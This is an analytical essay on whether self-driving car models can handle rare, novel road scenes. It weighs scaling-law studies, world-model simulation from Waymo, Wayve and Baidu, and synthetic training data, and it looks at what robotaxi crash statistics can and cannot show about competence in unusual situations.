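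An incomplete model should make mistakes that are consistent with each other. A system that mistakes the patrol car for an ordinary slow vehicle should also predict that the car will stay in its lane. The Fail2Drive model that detected a vehicle but still planned to drive into it at full speed seems instead to lack a connection between perception and planning. Oh and Lee's masking results also suggest that the models they tested represent causes poorly.

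Driving models can also fail when they understand the scene. Gao and colleagues' models usually planned turns correctly from a human driver's position, and small corrections to the heading fixed about half of the failed turns. The models evidently represented the turns well enough, but failed because they didn't correct their own errors.

Current models seem to represent roads and motion well enough to cope with some changes, but they seem much worse at representing causes and what people are trying to do. Most of the evidence for this comes from research models, so we can conclude less from it about Waymo's or Tesla's systems.

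The companies could test their systems by replaying a traffic break and changing one detail at a time. Turning off the patrol car's lights or moving it to the shoulder should change the planned path, but repainting it in another police force's colours should not. A system that responded this way across many changes would have at least a partial model of what the police are doing.

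## Can more data and simulated rare events close the gap?

More data and simulation can help a model handle rare scenes if they include those scenes or similar ones. In one study, adding fewer than a thousand examples of a difficult kind of scene improved a model's planned paths in such scenes by 17 per cent. There is much less evidence that simulated events prepare a model for scenes nobody thought to simulate.

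### How many examples a fleet collects

In March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate they would meet a scene that occurs once in ten million miles about 21 times a year. If the scene has several equally common variants, the number of examples of each is

n = M / (R × V)

Here M is the number of miles driven, R is the average number of miles between encounters, and V is the number of variants. Suppose engineers want examples of a traffic break by day and by night, on dry and wet roads, and on freeways with two, three or four lanes, which makes 12 variants. If all were equally common, the fleet would collect about 1.7 examples of each in a year, with an 18 per cent chance of collecting none of a particular one. Wet nights are less common than dry days, so some variants would take much longer to collect.

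Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would occur about 27 times over that distance. Some events are far rarer. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the US and that 0.064 per cent of crashes involve hitting a tree. That works out to one such crash every 836 million miles, or about four years of driving for Waymo's fleet.

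Tesla's much larger fleet would meet a once-in-ten-million-miles scene about as often in a day as Waymo's does in a year.

### What happens to average error as data grows

Researchers measure the value of more data by training many versions of a model and fitting a curve to the results. For the largest study of this kind in driving, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of manual driving. The models received the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights instead of camera images. They predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. With the best model size for each computing budget, the prediction loss followed

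L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the computing used in training, a and b are fitted numbers (b is negative), and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times as much computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant L∞ comes mainly from the limits of their data, such as overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene. It may also reflect how unpredictable traffic is.

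They also had the models drive in 30-second simulations. A model failed if it collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased, which is encouraging because good predictions often don't lead to good driving. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for this relationship.

The loss is an average over the data, most of which is uneventful driving such as going straight. The simulated scenes were more varied, but the study reports one total for all of them. The dataset covers 5.6 million miles, so a scene that occurs once in ten million miles has about a 43 per cent chance of appearing in it. The curves can't show how well a model would handle such a scene.

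Baniodeh and colleagues did find a way to get more from each recording. Models that learned only from the movements of surrounding road users could predict the Waymo car's own path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by Waymo staff. In a traffic break, every driver the police hold back demonstrates the right response, so a single encounter may contain several useful examples.

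Studies of models that use camera images are less encouraging. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Its error followed

y = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours and y is the error in the car's planned position after three seconds, relative to the error with 16 hours of data. Starting from 8,192 hours, a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. The formula implies that even unlimited data would improve the result by less than 7 per cent.

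Part of that limit comes from the model. A version with a larger image encoder needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's best result. But when Naumann and colleagues tested their models in closed loop, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. A larger planning network didn't help. The test used only two highway scenarios in artificial images, so the limit may be higher on real roads. An imitation model in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also approached a plateau in simulation after about 20,000 training scenes.

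### Adding the right examples

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared more data of every kind with more data of a particular kind. Their largest dataset had four million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. The average path error Y fell with the number of demonstrations X as

Y = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188)

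Under this formula, doubling the data cuts the error by 12 per cent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. The formula did not hold in closed-loop tests, where safety improved quickly at first but more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

The researchers then kept the total at two million demonstrations and increased the share of two kinds of scene that their model handled badly:

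| Scene | Number of examples | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The first increase in examples of the second scene added 842, or 0.04 per cent of the dataset, and cut the error in that scene by 17 per cent. By the general formula, cutting the average error by 17 per cent would take 2.7 times as much data of every kind.

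This is a strong argument for collecting difficult scenes deliberately, although the errors were measured in an open-loop test. Real recordings may not be enough, because the rarer of the two scenes started with 643 examples, and a fleet that meets a scene 21 times a year would need about 31 years to collect that many.

### Driving inside a world model

A world model is a generative model that produces simulated sensor data showing how a scene would unfold. Engineers start it from a recorded drive or a written description, and then it runs in a loop with the driving model:

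aₜ = π(x₁, …, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ W(x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ, c)

The driving model π receives the sensor data x up to time t and chooses an action aₜ. The world model W then uses that action and any conditions c, such as rain or a blocked lane, to generate the next camera images and, in some systems, lidar readings. If the car brakes, for example, a truck ahead grows more slowly from one image to the next.

To test a driving model, engineers run many simulated drives and count the failures. To train one, they must also supply a score for each drive, as in reinforcement learning, or an expert who provides the right action, because a generated flood doesn't come with the correct response.

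Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. According to *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), further training enabled the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Because it first learned from such varied videos, it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

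Engineers can control Waymo's simulation in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also use written prompts to change the weather or create an entire scene. When the simulated car strays far from a recorded route, Waymo's model fills in views the cameras never captured, whereas a simulator that only reconstructs the recorded street breaks down. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

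Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its February 2026 announcement, as The Decoder noted. One of the announcement's examples showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In April, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road. The cars' defect involved faster roads than a cul-de-sac, and Waymo hasn't said whether it had used simulated floods in training. Still, Waymo's ability to simulate floods evidently didn't mean its cars could handle them.

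Wayve has built three generations of its GAIA world model. GAIA-1, from 2023, had nine billion parameters and learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to The Decoder. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a successor that generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. Engineers can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters and about ten times as much training data as GAIA-2, EVMagz reports.

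Wayve uses GAIA-3 mainly to evaluate its driving software. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that early simulated tests closely matched real-road results and that the model cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth. A close match in ordinary driving wouldn't establish that GAIA-3 simulates rare events accurately, because there are few real results to compare them with.

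Baidu's Apollo World simulates complete trips, with cars and pedestrians that react to what the robotaxi does. Baidu trained it on over a billion selected frames, Lucia reports. Liang Wang called it "not a painter that generates videos, but an examiner". Testing in simulation could be valuable because Baidu road-tests each version for an average of 700,000 kilometres, which gives only about a 4 per cent chance of meeting a scene that occurs once in ten million miles.

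World models may also improve a driving model directly. A model trained by imitation learns only from the recorded action, which *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) calls sparse supervision. The paper reports that adding world modelling to training changes how performance improves with more data. NVIDIA suggests that OmniDreams, its real-time world model for closed-loop tests, could also serve as the core of a driving model.

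### Turning dashcam videos into training data

Many rare events have been filmed, but often by a single dashcam, while driving models take input from several synchronized cameras. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to generate the missing views.

The software first estimates the path of the car that filmed the video and smooths out the jitter. It then estimates how far away each part of the image is and works out where that part would appear in the other cameras' views. The rear cameras don't overlap with the front one, so for those views the software reuses earlier front images of places the car has since passed. A video-generation model fills in everything else, one view at a time, so that each view fits those already made. The result shows real footage of the rare event in front of the car, with artificial surroundings.

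Liu and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 on different mixtures of data and tested it in closed loop in AlpaSim. A higher score is better:

| Additional training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen clips | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 | 11.1% |
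| Random clips and rare scenes, real side views | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare scenes, generated side views | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0% |
| As in the row above, plus Waymo scenes with generated side views | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated side views worked nearly as well as real ones, with an average score of 0.748 compared with 0.764. This supports the paper's main claim that ordinary dashcam footage could become useful training data.

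About 85 per cent of the paper's headline rise, from 0.534 to 0.748, came from the randomly chosen clips. Adding the rare scenes with generated views raised the average score by only 0.032, and all of that gain came from complex intersections. Scores for cyclists and uncommon vehicles fell slightly, and the score for work zones hardly changed.

The test was also small. The paper mentions 53 events, but the collision percentages fit about 18 scenes or runs. If so, the drop from 11.1 per cent to zero means two fewer collisions, which could easily be chance.

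Adding Waymo's scenes helped in three categories but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the two sources contain. NVIDIA's rare scenes included 671 examples of cones or closures that overrode the usual lanes, compared with 52 in Waymo's, and 62 examples of workers or police directing traffic, compared with none in Waymo's. Much like Zheng and colleagues, they conclude that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

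### Learning from human takeovers

Fang and colleagues' CoReVLA, the system trained on human takeovers, uses the driving model's own failures to decide which scenes to collect. When the model collides or gets stuck in simulation, a person takes over in a replay of the scene. The system records the images, where the person was looking, what the person did and what the model had done. Training raises the probability that the model prefers the person's action:

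P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β × [g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)])

Here x is the scene, y⁺ is the person's action, y⁻ is the model's, and g is the model's score for an action. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability, and β sets how sharply that probability changes with the difference.

In one simulated scene, a car ahead changed lanes in the rain and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The model treated the lane change as extra room, kept its speed and braked too late. After training, the model changed lanes early and avoided the crash.

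Fang and colleagues report that refinement raised CoReVLA's Driving Score from 53.26 to 72.18 and its success rate from 20 to 50 per cent on Dev10, a small set of Bench2Drive scenarios. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, the model went from completing two to completing five. The earlier systems in the comparison apparently ran on the full benchmark, so CoReVLA's lead over them is uncertain.

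There is some evidence that the model applied what it learned to a different scene. In the simulator, a human driver had slowed down beside dense roadside plants before a pedestrian emerged from them. The trained model also slowed down in time in a Bench2Drive scene where a stopped vehicle hid a pedestrian. Novel situations require this kind of transfer, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

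### Scenes that nobody asked for

The main objection to simulation is that someone has to request each scene, and the world model has to predict correctly how it would unfold. An engineer who has never heard of a traffic break won't write a prompt for one. If the world model's training data included few traffic breaks, it might generate a patrol car that weaves for a moment and then drives on normally, or officers who don't react when the taxi passes them. A driving model trained on these scenes would learn that it can pass the patrol car.

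Genie 3's broad training makes this less of a problem for Waymo than for a company that uses only its own recordings. But videos of drivers trying to pass a traffic break are probably scarce, so the world model may still have to predict what happens next from few examples.

Engineers can use real failures to decide what to simulate. A world model could turn a recording of one encounter into a thousand variants with different weather, traffic and lanes, so 21 encounters a year would give 21,000 training examples. But those examples would contain only 21 independent records of how police and other drivers behaved, and the first encounter would happen before any of this training. Knowing about a problem also doesn't guarantee a general solution. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after its June work-zone fix.

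The best reply to the objection is that a model may not need every scene if it can combine parts it already knows. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing two of their 23 kinds of scene from training: passing an obstacle on a highway and queuing to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model made clearly larger errors in these scenes than in similar scenes it had trained on. With two million, the gap had narrowed sharply, and the model's error was lower in the highway scene than in the familiar ones. The researchers argue that the model had separately learned to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and that it combined the two.

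Learning each feature of a scene separately could greatly reduce the data a model needs. For example, five features with four options each make 1,024 combinations, but the model would have only 20 options to learn. The reduction depends on each feature having much the same effect in every combination, as an obstacle does at low and high speed.

In a traffic break, the right response to one feature depends on the others. Flashing lights on a weaving patrol car require the opposite response to flashing lights on a stopped one. A model that has learned each feature separately could still combine them wrongly. The Fail2Drive results are consistent with this limit, because the models did worst when a changed scene required a new kind of behaviour.

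Companies could test the reply by training one model with many simulated scenes of police controlling traffic, but no traffic breaks, and another without those scenes. They could then compare the two models on reconstructions of real traffic breaks. Waymo, Wayve and Baidu did not report results from such a test when they announced their world models.

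## Do low crash rates show that the cars can handle novelty?

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that its cars cope well with common dangers, such as another driver running a red light, but weak evidence about how they handle novel situations. The cars could mishandle a rare kind of scene half the time without visibly raising the crash rate, and many failures in those scenes, such as blocking an ambulance, aren't crashes.

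### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
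| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. The serious-injury figure could get worse, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it has the police report.

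Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for the areas where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

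The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles. Time of day doesn't explain the result. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 am, but a later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that Waymo's cars had lower injury and airbag crash rates than human drivers in every period it examined.

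The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 at the human rate. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 single-vehicle crashes instead of 72. The reduction was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and other drivers cause many of those.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, avoided the adjustment for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence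 interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent).

The comparison depends heavily on which human crash rate is used as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure is lower partly because it covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. In a deliberately harsh comparison with the IIHS's human rate for all its cities, 1.49, Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is still 55 per cent lower, even though Waymo has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not.

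Insurance claims show similar results and don't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

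Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, rather than from driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much empty cars lower the share of crashes that injure someone, using driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of these crashes, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

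There is therefore good evidence of a large safety benefit on the streets Waymo serves. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study includes a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate one.

### Baidu's "10 times safer" claim

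At a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies the claim to Baidu's own service. The only support it reports is a total of 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) of autonomous driving and Baidu's statement that it has "an excellent safety record".

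This is nearly as far as Waymo's cars have driven, so Baidu could have enough data for a serious comparison. But the report gives no crash count or human benchmark, and doesn't specify whether "safer" refers to deaths, injuries or all collisions. It also doesn't separate driverless kilometres from supervised ones.

Waymo's results don't show how often another company's cars crash, since rates may differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, a rival that has since closed, had a higher crash rate than Waymo in early San Francisco data. Li's claim may be true, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

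### From few crashes to competence

Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle over a lifetime. Its fleet has driven about 360 lifetimes' worth of miles, if a lifetime of driving is 12,500 miles a year for 60 years, or 750,000 miles.

Waymo's examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. A large fleet meets these scenes regularly, and a car that handles them badly will often hit someone. The argument from low crash rates therefore works well for them, and the fall in intersection crashes supports it.

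It works less well when a scene is rare or a mistake in it seldom hurts anyone. The rate of injury crashes is roughly a sum over all kinds of scene:

injury crashes per mile = Σ fᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ

Here f is how often a scene occurs per mile, m is the share of encounters the car mishandles, and h is the share of those mistakes that injure someone. Crash statistics measure the total across all scenes, while competence in a particular scene depends on m.

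Suppose a scene occurs once in ten million miles, the car mishandles it half the time, and one mistake in a hundred injures someone. These mistakes would add one injury crash every two billion miles. Waymo's fleet would have met the scene about 27 times so far and mishandled it 13 or 14 times. The chance that any of those mistakes injured someone would be only about 13 per cent. Eliminating them would lower Waymo's injury crash rate by less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

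Mistakes could also be much more frequent than crashes. If one mistake in a hundred led to an injury crash, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be consistent with a mistake about every 15,000 miles, or about 270 a week for a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

A car could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be deadly in a rare situation. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. If a car met a certain situation once every 100 million miles and killed someone half the time, that would add one fatal crash every 200 million miles, less than a quarter of the human rate.

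The average crash rate does limit the total harm from rare scenes. Waymo's injury rate would rise to its human benchmark only if there were about 6,200 kinds of scene like the once-in-ten-million-miles example. Its cars can therefore fail badly in many novel situations and still prevent many injuries. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

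### Events that haven't happened yet

When an event has never occurred, statisticians often use the rule of three to work out how common it could still be. If there have been no events in n miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about

r = 3 / n

If an event occurs at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3.

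Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one fatal crash every 17 million miles, almost three times the human rate. Waymo has driven much farther since, but says it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

The same limit applies to Baidu. Even if its cars had no fatal crashes in 242 million miles, this would only show that their fatal crash rate was at least 44 per cent below that of the human drivers in the IIHS study. It would not establish a tenfold difference in deaths.

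Evidence of how the cars handle a novel situation comes from their encounters with it rather than their total miles. If Waymo's cars had handled all 27 encounters with a once-in-ten-million-miles scene correctly, their true failure rate could still be about 11 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 per cent would take about 300 encounters without a mistake, or over 14 years of driving at four million miles a week. If the fleet has never met a scene, its record sets no useful limit on how often it would fail there.

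The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant and that events are independent. Neither holds well for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo mostly pools miles from all its software versions, so a new version is credited with the good record of older ones, as happened with the 2025 update that made its cars drive past school buses. A new version might cover four million miles in its first week, but even human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash over that distance. A power cut or an earthquake can also make hundreds of cars fail at once, which years of separate trips would not reveal.

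### Staying out of trouble without reading the scene

A company can keep its crash rate low by avoiding scenes its cars handle badly. Waymo did this when it kept its cars off flood-prone roads and later off freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snow. Waymo's statistics fairly measure the safety of the whole service, including these limits and the help of remote staff, but they don't show how the driving model would perform without those limits and that help.

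The limits on where the cars drive matter most when they change. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate one. Mistakes are more dangerous at freeway speed, so h could rise sharply even if the cars misread no more scenes than before. A low crash rate on city streets was therefore poor evidence that the cars were ready for freeway work zones.

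A cautious car can also avoid crashes without understanding the scene. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary at impact 65 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. Some of the driverless cars may have stopped because their software couldn't determine what to do, but others may have been letting passengers in or out, and we can't tell from the data how often each was the reason.

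Waymo's cars do not appear to be rear-ended more often than human-driven ones, as they might be if they often stopped abruptly. Teoh and colleagues estimated that other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often, although the confidence interval extends just far enough to include no difference.

But a stopped car can do harm without a collision. The crash rate doesn't include the ambulance that a Waymo car delayed for 40 minutes in San Francisco, or the 24 reported entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police count vehicles in human crashes the same way, but if two drivers collided while steering around a stopped Waymo, the comparison would leave out the Waymo's part in the crash.

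*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Rivers notes that cars with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes still struggled to stop for police and to avoid overtaking on the shoulder, which most people do reliably.

### How often do people get the same scenes wrong?

People also pass stopped school buses, drive into floods and ignore road closures, so Waymo's mistakes don't by themselves show that its cars are worse than human drivers in these situations. A fair comparison needs the share of these encounters that each handles wrongly, which most of the available figures for human drivers don't measure.

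The best data come from school buses. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks US bus drivers to count illegal passes on one school day a year, and it estimates that tens of millions occur nationally each year. The mistake is therefore common, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many drivers stopped correctly. The same information is missing for Waymo. Researchers could use bus cameras to count the human drivers and Waymo cars that stopped as well as those that passed.

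The National Weather Service warns that over half of US flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water, but nobody records the drivers who turn back or get through safely. Police crash data have a similar gap for closed lanes, since they include a driver who hits a barrier but not one who drives in and out without damage. So nobody can say with confidence whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more or less often than human drivers do.

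The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. Teoh and colleagues point out that average crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive rather than how well a person can drive. The average is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries. A sober, attentive driver is a more informative standard for judging whether a car can interpret an officer's signals, because a drunk driver's failure doesn't show that the scene is hard to understand.

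### Measures that would capture novelty better

The most useful addition would be an error rate for each kind of scene:

error rate = encounters mishandled / all encounters

Closed lanes and school buses are common enough for companies to measure this within months. Waymo, Tesla, Baidu and Wayve don't regularly publish such rates, although NHTSA has asked Waymo for the data behind a school bus rate.

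Regulators already collect some measures of failures that don't involve a crash, such as Waymo's count of long stops during the San Francisco power cut. If companies reported such stops and their mileage every month, the figures would show how often their cars get stuck. The rate of remote-assistance requests, which companies refused to give Senator Markey, would also be useful.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. This would let researchers compare more companies' crash rates and detect changes sooner. Researchers would still learn little from crash rates about how the cars handle scenes that seldom lead to crashes. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that "there's a lot of ways to measure safety" and called crash rates a really important one.

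Simulation can test dangerous scenes without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that kill people, such as speeding and inattention. But crashes by human drivers are the wrong sample for finding scenes that people handle easily and software doesn't, such as a traffic break.

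An independent tester could stage novel scenes on a closed road or in simulation, using the same software that runs in the passenger cars and keeping the scenes secret until the test. Three hundred varied runs without a mistake would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for scenes of that kind. The fleet would need years on public roads to establish the same thing. The company would also have to disclose what its training covered, so that the tester could leave out those scenes.
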